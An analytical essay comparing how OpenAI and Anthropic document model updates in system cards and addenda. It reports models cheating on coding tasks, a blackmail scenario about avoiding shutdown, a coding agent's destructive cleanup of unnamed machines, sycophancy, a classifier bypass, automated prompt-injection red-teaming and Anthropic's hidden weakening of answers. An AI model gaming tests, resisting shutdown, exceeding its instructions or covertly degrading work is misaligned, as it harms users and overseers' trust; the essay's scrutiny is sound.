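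OpenAI may have announced an update elsewhere even if its model release notes have no entry for it. The notes also lack an entry for the launch of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI announced in a blog post. But users can't treat the notes as a complete record, and checking a second page doesn't always fill the gaps. OpenAI lists a system card addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026. Two days later, its general ChatGPT notes had entries for October 29 about usage limits but none about Luna.

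OpenAI has been more open about some small changes of tone. It announced a system prompt change in January 2026 and a reduction in teaser phrases that March, both of which it could easily have left out. It had also followed through, to some extent, on its promise to test for sycophancy. On August 15, 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was making GPT-5's default personality "warmer", with small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality. It gave no score, but users learned that it had checked for the fault that caused the April rollback.

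OpenAI kept the promise about limitations only briefly. On June 7, 2025, it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could reduce audio quality and might occasionally produce sounds resembling adverts, gibberish or background music. Three days later, the limitations section of its note on o3-pro listed unavailable features, such as image generation, rather than flaws in the answers. No entry in the model release notes from then until August 2026 has a limitations section, and that includes the entry for the GPT-5.5 Instant update of May 2026.

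### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On May 14, 2025, twelve days after its second explanation, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of test results for its models. System cards report safety results at launch, but OpenAI said the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis", with periodic updates. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, reported that OpenAI intended to update the hub with "major model updates".

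Readers could use the hub to compare models on a selected test. It covered disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether models follow the system prompt when a user's instructions conflict with it. It had no category for sycophancy. OpenAI described the results as a subset of its safety work, to be read alongside its system cards. If a model kept its name through several snapshots, the hub would have needed to show which snapshot each score belonged to. The commitment to "major model updates" is also narrower than the promise to announce subtle changes.

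OpenAI revised the hub after launch. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outside tutorial from early 2026, describes a newer and harder set of disallowed-content tests, called Production Benchmarks, that was not in the original text. OpenAI still listed the hub in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025). By August 2026, however, OpenAI was directing readers of its main safety page to a "deployment safety hub", and the deployment safety page of November 2026 lists system cards and addenda but not the older hub. OpenAI seems to have stopped relying on the Safety Evaluations Hub, though it may not have formally closed it.

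The newer page is useful because it collects the addenda in one place. But each document has its own table, and scores in different cards generally aren't comparable. The original hub was meant to let readers follow many models on the same test over time, which is hard to do with these separate documents.

### The October 2025 addendum

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. In the release note, OpenAI said that mental health experts had guided the work and that the model was better at calming conversations and directing people to crisis services. OpenAI also began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models. It said that GPT-5 Instant performed "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on such questions, but included no scores in the note.

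The scores followed on October 27, 24 days after deployment, in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card on sensitive conversations. It compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant with the October 3 version, so readers know which snapshots OpenAI tested. A selection of the results, in percent:

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3 | 92.6 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7 | 97.6 |
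| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Sexual content: exploitative | 78.5 | 91.0 |
| Extremism | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Factual questions: accuracy | 46 | 44 |
| Factual questions: hallucination rate (lower is better) | 49 | 52 |

The first six rows show how often the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow, as judged by another language model. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had neither test in August, so it later ran both on the August 15 version.

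The model's scores improved in 12 of the 13 categories of disallowed content and fell slightly in the other, extremism. It also resisted jailbreaks better in all four categories tested. But its hallucinations on factual questions rose by three percentage points. That rise is probably real, because the test has about 4,000 questions, and if OpenAI asked each one once, chance would typically move a score by less than one point. Most people would accept such a small rise in return for better answers to users in crisis, but it is the kind of known limitation that OpenAI had promised to include in its announcements.

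OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The August model's 27.3% therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled nearly three-quarters of all conversations with people in mental distress. Choosing cases this way also favors the newer model. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 conversations, at random. If a tester keeps only the 100 that the first model failed, the first model scores zero on them and the second about 90%, though they are equally good overall. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the August model passed some of the cases, but it may account for part of the gain.

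OpenAI said in the addendum and in a blog post from the same day, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that it had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. But the addendum's scores imply reductions of about 90% for mental health, 95% for emotional reliance and 45% for the two self-harm tests. The 65–80% figure must therefore come from another measurement, which OpenAI doesn't explain in the addendum. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported a rise from 77% to 91% for suicide-related responses, which matches neither self-harm row in the addendum.

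The addendum's baseline is the model from August 15, when OpenAI released the "warmer" personality update and reported no increase in sycophancy. The addendum leaves out the August 7 launch version of GPT-5, so readers can't tell whether the warmer personality changed how well the model handled mental health. It also has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, which readers would need to check the claim behind OpenAI's decision to send distressed users to a different model.

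### Is it reasonable to publish afterwards?

Some harms are too rare to measure well before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that undesirable answers in sensitive conversations are extremely uncommon and the company's A/B tests fairly small, so its early estimates have wide margins of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 conversations go badly and an update would cut this to six. In a test of 50,000 conversations with each model, OpenAI would expect five bad ones with the old model and three with the new, and chance could easily reverse the order. With 50 million conversations each, the figures would be about 5,000 and 3,000, and the improvement would be obvious.

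This is a good reason to publish some results later, but it doesn't explain the wait in October. The scores in the addendum came from offline tests, which don't require the public to be using the model. OpenAI has since used past conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ordinary use. Such estimates can't fully replace live data, since people may respond differently to a new model's answers, but they let OpenAI learn more before release.

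The need to act quickly is a better defence of the October update. More than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and if the new model was safer for people in crisis, it would have been wrong to leave them with the old one while staff finished a report. But OpenAI could have released the update on October 3 with just a table of scores and added the full account later. If it had not run the tests by then, the delay would be harder to defend, because OpenAI had already told users that the new model was good enough to take over sensitive conversations.

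Writing a long report for every adjustment to a model's style is also impractical. But a developer may not know in advance which adjustments are minor. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A short note identifying the snapshot, the tests and any results that got worse would take much less work than a system card.

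Late publication matters most to the people using the model in the meantime. Someone who relied on ChatGPT during a mental health crisis in early October, or a relative or therapist of theirs, had no figures to judge the new version by. Outside researchers couldn't question the choice of tests until the update had been live for weeks. The sycophantic GPT-4o was live for about five days, so with a 24-day delay its safety results would have appeared long after the rollback.

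Publishing scores earlier would not necessarily have stopped the April release, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test to report. Users noticed the problem without any scores. But if the release note had said that OpenAI was now training on thumbs-up ratings and that some testers thought the model seemed off, researchers would have known what to look for on the first day.

OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, 16 days after the one on sensitive conversations. It compared the new model with both the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, and included offline results alongside early estimates from A/B tests. On the offline mental health and emotional reliance tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version but better than the August one. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating. A slight decline may not justify blocking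 a launch, but OpenAI did not say how large a decline would, so outsiders can't tell how it applied its promise to treat such problems as launch-blocking.

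## GPT-5.6: two versions under one name and an update to the system card

In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a model that scored worse on a self-harm test than the one it replaced, and published the scores the same day. From then on, two versions were in use under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report on the new version is detailed enough for readers to check much of the company's reasoning, which makes it a good one for learning how to read an addendum.

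### Four texts in six weeks

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI published the first system card on June 26, when it opened a limited preview. Before the general release, the blogger thezvi reviewed that card in *GPT-5.6* and called it "a light read" that left out a lot of what Anthropic puts in its cards.

The full card came out with the general release on July 9. OpenAI evidently built it on the preview card, because it contains a note about plots updated on June 27, twelve days earlier. On August 3, OpenAI added a passage to the card about a new way of attacking the models. Three days later it published a separate 28-page document, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

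The system card update covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, kept the earlier versions, so a subscriber could use both versions of Sol at the same time. OpenAI labels the new versions "August" and the earlier ones "July", and writes that the new versions "are distinct from, and do not replace" the earlier ones. OpenAI doesn't say in the introduction which version API customers get, so a company that builds on `gpt-5.6-sol` can't tell from the introduction which scores apply to its product.

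OpenAI calls the August document a system card, but it works as an addendum. Readers need the July card for the threat models and most of the detail on safeguards.

### The self-harm result

In one of OpenAI's tests, a simulated user keeps up a long conversation and presses the model, and the conversation changes course depending on how the model replies. OpenAI considers this more rigorous than its older tests, which use a fixed dialogue. It checks every reply and reports the share that complies with its policies. These are the results in the August document, in percent:

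| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (launch) | GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

ChatGPT was using the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant when OpenAI switched. The self-harm score fell from 96.7% for that version to 90.1% for August Sol, which means the share of unsafe replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

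The score is calculated per reply, so even a small difference can add up over a long conversation. If each reply failed independently, a ten-reply conversation would include at least one unsafe reply 29% of the time with the June model and 65% of the time with August Sol. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true figures lower.

In the text next to the results, OpenAI acknowledges a "statistically significant regression" for Sol but doesn't mention Luna, whose unsafe share also rose, to 8.9%. Luna seems to be the new default for people on the Free and Go plans, so its result may affect more users than Sol's. OpenAI mentions neither increase in the document's introduction.

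The decline is also limited to one kind of test. On the self-harm test with fixed conversations, August Sol scored 93.4%, about the same as the June model's 93.7%, and it did slightly better than the June model on a self-harm test for users under 18. The new weakness seems to be in long conversations with a persistent user. These tests again use deliberately difficult cases, so the 9.9% doesn't apply to ordinary conversations about self-harm.

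### OpenAI's reason for releasing it

OpenAI released the model because it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online experiments with users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the offline and online results differed.

This is some evidence. In the July card, OpenAI estimated that about 0.02% of July Sol's replies in ChatGPT would break its mental health rules. If the rate for self-harm is similar and OpenAI compared 50,000 replies from each model, it would expect ten unsafe replies from the old model. It would expect 30 from the new one if the threefold increase carried over to ordinary use, and it would probably notice that difference. But it could easily miss a rise from ten to 13. It could also miss a large increase among the few people who have long and desperate conversations with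 ChatGPT, because they contribute few of the replies in an experiment.

OpenAI published the unfavourable test result to three decimal places but gave no figures for the live experiments that outweighed it, including how many people took part, how often unsafe replies occurred, or how large an increase the experiments could have detected. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to block launches over certain behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. That promise did not name self-harm, but in August 2026 the company again gave favourable live results more weight than an unfavourable test.

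OpenAI could also have estimated the effect from past conversations, as it had for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For the July card, it used this method to forecast that Sol would give roughly 40% fewer unsafe mental health replies than GPT-5.5 and 40% more disallowed sexual content, though both were rare. The August document has no such forecast for the new versions.

### The gains on the other side

The new models scored higher on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model helps clinicians, another skill that affects people's safety. August Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because OpenAI adjusts the scores for length to offset the extra chances a longer answer has to earn points. Sol's raw score was 56.6, and the adjustment lowered it by 2.6 points. Its answers averaged 2,894 characters, 894 over the allowance,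 and the deduction is 1.47 points per 500 extra characters.

OpenAI also found that Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts, including a set of medical, legal and financial questions. Luna made over 60% fewer errors on that set and about 30% fewer on the other two.

These gains would help far more people than the decline on the self-harm test would hurt, since health questions are common and conversations like those in the test are presumably rare. But an unsafe reply about self-harm can, at worst, lead to a death, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed the gains against the decline. It also doesn't discuss whether it could have kept the June model for conversations about self-harm, although in 2025 it sent sensitive conversations to a different model.

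The two results also have different baselines. OpenAI measured the self-harm decline against the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The health table labels its baseline "GPT-5.5 Instant" without a month, and this appears to be the launch version from May. If the May or June update had already improved the model's medical answers, users switching in August would have gained less than 15.6 points.

### What "comparable" means

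OpenAI describes August Sol as comparable to the June model on most of the safety tests, and defines this as "no statistically significant difference". This is weaker than evidence that the models are equally safe, because a small test can miss a large change. The extremism test, for example, probably has 53 conversations, since all its scores in the August table match whole numbers of conversations out of 53. The June model's 94.3% would then be 50 safe answers and August Sol's 90.6% would be 48. With a test of this size, Sol's score would have needed to fall to about 79% before a standard statistical test counted the drop as significant.

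OpenAI lists gore and sexual content as exceptions for Sol. The unsafe share for sexual content rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. OpenAI says an additional safeguard outside the model is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, but OpenAI tested the model without it, so the table can't show how well the two work together. For Luna, OpenAI lists only gore as an exception, which someone who read only the text could easily take for a decline, but Luna's gore score rose from 82.7% to 86.5%.

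The results for users under 18 are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but says in the same paragraph that it found no statistically significant differences. It does not list the largest improvement in the table, from 63.5% to 80.8% on eating disorders, among the gains. OpenAI had not included a dedicated set of tests for teenagers before, so the results cannot be compared with those in an earlier card.

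In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI's August document reports only one test of this, involving connected services. August Sol scored 100%, but July Sol had too, and GPT-5.5 Instant had scored at least 99.8%, so the test could no longer show an improvement. In the July card, OpenAI had also used a harder test involving search and software functions, on which July Sol scored 91.0% and July Luna 89.7%, but the August document has no scores for it. OpenAI says in the text that Luna did as well as earlier Instant models on prompt injection, but the table doesn't include Luna.

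### The missing comparison with July Sol

The safety tables in the August document compare the new models with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, but not with July Sol. This makes sense for most ChatGPT users, who had been using GPT-5.5 Instant. But some Plus and Pro subscribers had presumably been using July Sol, since OpenAI describes the Sol that subscribers on those plans received as "updated" and the July card refers to safeguards for Sol in ChatGPT. Those subscribers can't tell from the August document whether the update made Sol safer.

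Readers could try to compare the versions using the two documents. On the self-harm test with a simulated user, OpenAI reported 85.6% for July Sol and 90.1% for August Sol, which looks like an improvement. Sol's score on the test covering sexual content involving minors fell from 97.3% to 92.2%. On HealthBench Professional, August Sol scored 6.5 points lower than July Sol's 60.5, and August Luna scored 11.6 points lower than July Luna.

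None of these differences is firm evidence, because OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and the July tables don't specify a setting for these scores. July Sol may have done better on health questions only because OpenAI let it reason longer. Subscribers can also use a slider to choose how much effort the August model uses, but the safety scores cover only the lowest setting.

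The tables for severe risks are better on this point. These belong to the part of the document on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, which has levels called High and Critical. Several of them include July Sol:

| Test in the August document | July Sol | August Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the protein design that binds (warning level 30%) | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins (warning level 90%) | 13.7% | 12.55% |
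| Safe replies to severe biological requests | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| Safe replies to dual-use biological requests | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| Safe replies to hacking requests from real use | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| Safe replies to artificial hacking requests | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The first two rows measure ability, so lower scores are less worrying. Both versions scored far below the level at which OpenAI would consider the Critical category. In the other four rows, higher scores are safer, and August Sol scored higher in three of them.

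OpenAI skipped a third biology test for August Sol, in which the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. OpenAI decides the Critical question by a majority of the three tests, and August Sol had already scored below the warning levels on the other two, so the third could not change the outcome. But this was the test on which July Sol had come closest to the warning level, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. Because OpenAI skipped it, readers don't know whether August Sol came closer.

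OpenAI placed the new models below Critical for cybersecurity because their measured abilities were similar to those of their predecessors, including July Sol. This similarity is harder for readers to check, because OpenAI's table of simulated attacks on computer networks compares August Sol with GPT-5.5 and older models, not July Sol. August Sol succeeded in 10 of the 12 scenarios with a result, and GPT-5.5 in 12 of 13. OpenAI also ran all the cybersecurity tests on near-final checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), not the released models. It said that it had added no training designed to improve hacking skills between those checkpoints and the release.

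OpenAI did not test whether the models can speed up AI research, again because of their similarity to the July release. The August document also lacks an alignment chapter like the one in the July card. There, OpenAI reported that July Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions when working as a coding agent. In one case, it ran a destructive cleanup on three virtual machines that the user had not named. That risk is smaller in ordinary chats, and Codex kept the July version, so there was less need to repeat tests of this behavior. But the chapter also covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including how often the model hid its uncertainty, and the same results for the new version would have been useful.

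### Three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant

An older model's score can change from one system card to the next because OpenAI has updated the model, revised the test or rerun it. Readers usually can't tell which of these caused the difference.

The August document shows the effect of updates to GPT-5.5 Instant by listing the launch, May and June versions in separate columns. Their self-harm scores were 83.9%, 85.2% and 96.7%. If OpenAI had shown only the launch version, August Sol would have appeared to improve on it by more than six points. If it had shown only the June version, readers would have seen a decline but not known that the higher score was recent. Scores on all three self-harm tests that OpenAI reports for adults, including one with images, improved between May and June, so OpenAI may have targeted self-harm in that update.

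The release notes gave users little idea of these changes. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch post of May 5, the company reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and announced that the model would also be available in the API as `chat-latest`. The note of May 28 described answers that were easier to read, with fewer bullet points. According to the August table, the model's safety scores also changed substantially with that update:

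| Test (percent safe) | Launch, May 5 | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm (fixed conversations) | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 |

Most of these were improvements, so OpenAI had no obvious motive to hide them. But researchers testing the model in early June would have had good reason to think only its style had changed since launch. Two scores in the table also got worse in June. The unsafe share rose from 1.1% to 3.0% on sexual content, and from 0.9% to 6.1% on sexual content involving minors. The August document appeared 43 days after the June update.

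The June update was also harder to find. It is missing from OpenAI's model release notes, and the June 9 update to the launch post concerns personalization. OpenAI's August document links to a June 24 entry in the general ChatGPT release notes, apparently as the source for the June update, but the link leads to the Amharic edition of the help page.

The safety overview in the GPT-6 Astra card repeatedly compares Astra with "GPT-5.6 Sol" without giving a month, so it is unclear which version OpenAI used. OpenAI's general rule is to use the latest version of an older model, which would be August Sol. But one comparison uses more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, and Codex was still using July Sol in August. The labels OpenAI had introduced a month earlier would have shown which version it meant.

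### Revisions and change logs

The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards on OpenAI's Deployment Safety site have a "Change log" under the title. The Astra log lists dated revisions with explanations. OpenAI also marks changes elsewhere in its cards, so readers who check only the log may miss them.

In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI states that it updated the card on April 24, 2026, one day after the date in the model's API name, to add information about safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. OpenAI gives the subject of the revision there but does not identify the new paragraphs. Edits to the page can also be trivial. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records one from August 2 that only replaced a link to other research.

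The August 3 addition to the GPT-5.6 card is easier to identify because OpenAI put "Added August 3, 2026" at the start of the new text. It describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. GPT-Red learned which strategies work through repeated practice, and it is particularly good at prompt injection. OpenAI used it both to play a user who tries to override higher-priority instructions and to plant hostile instructions in material from outside tools. In each case, GPT-Red controlled one message, and OpenAI measured how often the attack succeeded.

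The PDF of the July card doesn't include this passage, so anyone can compare it with the web page to see what OpenAI added. But people who saved or cited the PDF may not know that the card has changed. The difference became important a month later, when OpenAI tested Astra with "the GPT‑Red automated evaluations introduced in the GPT‑5.6 system card" and dropped its older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. On attacks through outside material, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The July PDF includes only the older prompt injection tests.

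OpenAI also left the demanding new GPT-Red tests out of the August document, although it published that document three days after adding them to the July card. For the models about to reach most ChatGPT users, it reported only the easy test.

### The addenda of October 2026

OpenAI's later updates have more informative titles. OpenAI lists three for October 2026: "GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update", "Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra" and "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card: October 29, 2026 Update". The last two use the word "addendum" and name the card they extend, so readers know from the title that they also need that card. Readers of "GPT-5.6 — August Updates" have to work this out from the text.

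The Terra addendum covers a model with a new version number and a different name from its parent card. The addendum's title makes its link to that card clear, but a customer who searches for a "GPT-6.1 Terra System Card" may conclude that there isn't one. Luna's parent card is less obvious because OpenAI had put Luna's launch results in an appendix to the Astra card.

GPT-6 Luna also shows why the full date is useful. OpenAI could distinguish its GPT-5.6 versions by month because it released one set in July and another in August. But GPT-6 Luna has two October documents, and if they cover different versions, "GPT-6 Luna (October)" could mean either. The full date in the addendum's title avoids this ambiguity, provided OpenAI also uses it in the score tables of later cards.

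## Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5: an addendum and a relaunch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Opus 4, and documented it in a 22-page addendum to the Claude 4 system card. By June 2026 its documents were much longer, and the system card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages. Anthropic then changed Fable 5's safeguards three times in two months. It described the first change in a revised card and the other two in blog posts.

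### What Anthropic retested for Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, determined how much of the testing was compulsory. Anthropic explains in the addendum that a model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also met the standard if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out the model's abilities had accumulated.

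Because each update is compared with the last fully assessed model, small updates can add up to require a full assessment. Suppose each update has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The third would have about 3.4 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth would pass the fourfold threshold and need a full assessment. No update would reach that threshold if each were compared only with its immediate predecessor.

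Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, and that the policy therefore required no further testing. Readers can roughly check the six-month condition from the release dates. Anthropic gave no estimate of effective compute, so for the other condition they have to rely on the tests that it ran voluntarily. These are some of the results:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to requests that break Anthropic's rules | 97.27% | 98.76% |
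| Refusals of acceptable requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Hard software repairs solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Virus design, second task (maximum 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 9% | 12% |

In the first row, the share of harmful replies fell from 2.73% to 1.24%. This is a real improvement, since the margins of error are well under half a point, but Anthropic ran the test only in English. The last row concerns reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task through a shortcut, such as writing code that just outputs the expected answer. Anthropic disclosed at launch that Opus 4.1 might do this somewhat more often than Opus 4 in real use. Opus 4.1 solved about 44% of the software repairs, below the warning level of 50%.

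Anthropic published conclusions without scores for several other tests. It found Opus 4.1 "similar" or "comparable" to Opus 4 on child safety, political bias, malicious coding, malicious use of a computer and prompt injection. OpenAI also used the word "comparable" for GPT-5.6, but it published the supporting scores.

Anthropic also had a copy of Opus 4 hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, most of them about extreme situations such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also seemed slightly more likely to suspect a test, which Anthropic called concerning because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a separate scenario where blackmail was the model's only way to avoid being shut down, the two models did not differ significantly. Anthropic ran that test on models still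 in training, which were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones.

For Opus 4.1, Anthropic left out every dangerous-capability test that needed human participants, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also skipped a second set of AI research tests and a survey of its own staff. Government partners did no new testing before release, and Anthropic said their assessments of Opus 4 "remain relevant". Anthropic kept the same level of protection as for Opus 4, ASL-3, and the same defences against prompt injection.

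Carrying these conclusions over is reasonable if the two models are alike, and most of the automated scores suggest they are. An expert working with the model for days might still notice something a fixed set of questions misses. Anthropic sells Opus 4.1 under a dated name that always refers to the same snapshot, so outsiders could at least test it themselves.

The addendum also corrects the card it extends. In one coding test, the model gets an impossible task and instructions not to cheat. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time, but changed this to 19% in a footnote to the addendum. Opus 4.1 scored 18%. Without the correction, readers would have thought cheating had more than tripled, when it had hardly changed.

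### When a new model needs a new risk analysis

Anthropic has since published full system cards for minor versions, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* introduced a second kind of document, the Risk Report. The company committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

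A Risk Report assesses the overall risk from all of Anthropic's models at the time, given the company's safeguards. A system card covers one model and explains whether it changes that assessment, so a new release doesn't automatically require a new Risk Report. According to the Fable 5 card, if Anthropic releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a risk analysis of the new model. It can do this in the system card, as it did for Fable 5.

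Anthropic gives no number for "significantly" where it states this rule in the card, so the threshold is vaguer than the old factor of four. A model now also has to exceed everything Anthropic has analysed, so a cheaper model can improve greatly without triggering the rule. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 30, 2026, was the most capable model in the Sonnet line but less capable than Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic still wrote a system card for it with a risk assessment, and reported that its alignment risk (the risk that the model itself acts against human intentions) was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

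That finding points to a gap in the rule, because capability is only one of the things that can make a model riskier. The 2025 GPT-4o update that flattered people changed the model's behaviour, and a rule based only on capability would probably not have covered it. Such a rule would also not cover a change in the safeguards around the same weights.

Anthropic has revised the policy often. It released version 3.1 on April 2, partly to clarify what counts as a dangerous level of skill at AI research. The Fable 5 card cites version 3.3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. To judge whether Anthropic followed its policy for a given model, readers first have to find the version in force at the time.

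### The limits Fable 5 users could not see

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that block requests in areas such as hacking and biology. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user.

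Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the system card described a safeguard that worked differently from the others. It limited help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful in a way "not visible to the user". The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

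Anthropic feared speeding up AI development in general, and in particular helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. It argued that enforcing this ban technically would avoid helping the "actors most willing to violate these terms".

Within hours, AI researchers and policy experts objected, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to underhandedly lose access to leading models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else,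 which would still advance the technology and would increase Anthropic's lead.

One reason to hide such a limit is that a user who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, and a rival laboratory has the skill and motive to keep trying. But Anthropic had announced the limit in a public document, so its rivals already knew to be suspicious of weak answers. Everyone else knew this too, so a researcher with an ordinary question couldn't tell whether a poor answer was Fable 5's best effort. Someone measuring how well the model designs training systems might also have published the weakened score as its real ability. The figure of 0.03% understates the effect on people who build or study AI, who would send most of those three requests in 10,000.

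Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and the company promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed this but thought dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better. Howard's objection still applies to a visible limit, since Anthropic doesn't apply the limit to itself.

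Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The card now describes a classifier that sends these requests to an Opus model and shows app users which model answered. In the API, the classifier blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Anthropic says the classifier is narrow and shouldn't affect most AI research. Anthropic kept its justification almost word for word.

The changelog lists each section that Anthropic edited for this reason but doesn't include the original text, though Anthropic had quoted the old wording of one commitment in the Opus 4.6 card. Readers who want the original paragraph need an earlier copy of the card or the press coverage. Anthropic kept one trace of it in a chapter on the model's possible welfare, where it still discusses concerns about the first version of the safeguard and labels them as concerns about that version.

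On the same day, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The correction matters because the two names refer to the same weights with and without certain safeguards, so readers could have attributed the scores to a product most of them couldn't use.

### The suspension and the relaunch

The next day, June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, according to Anthropic's June 30 post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

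The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that this revealed no special danger. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

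Part of the disagreement was about what the safeguards were for. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only requests within this margin. If so, the system had worked as designed, but a government official who read that someone had bypassed the safeguards would have had little reason to know that.

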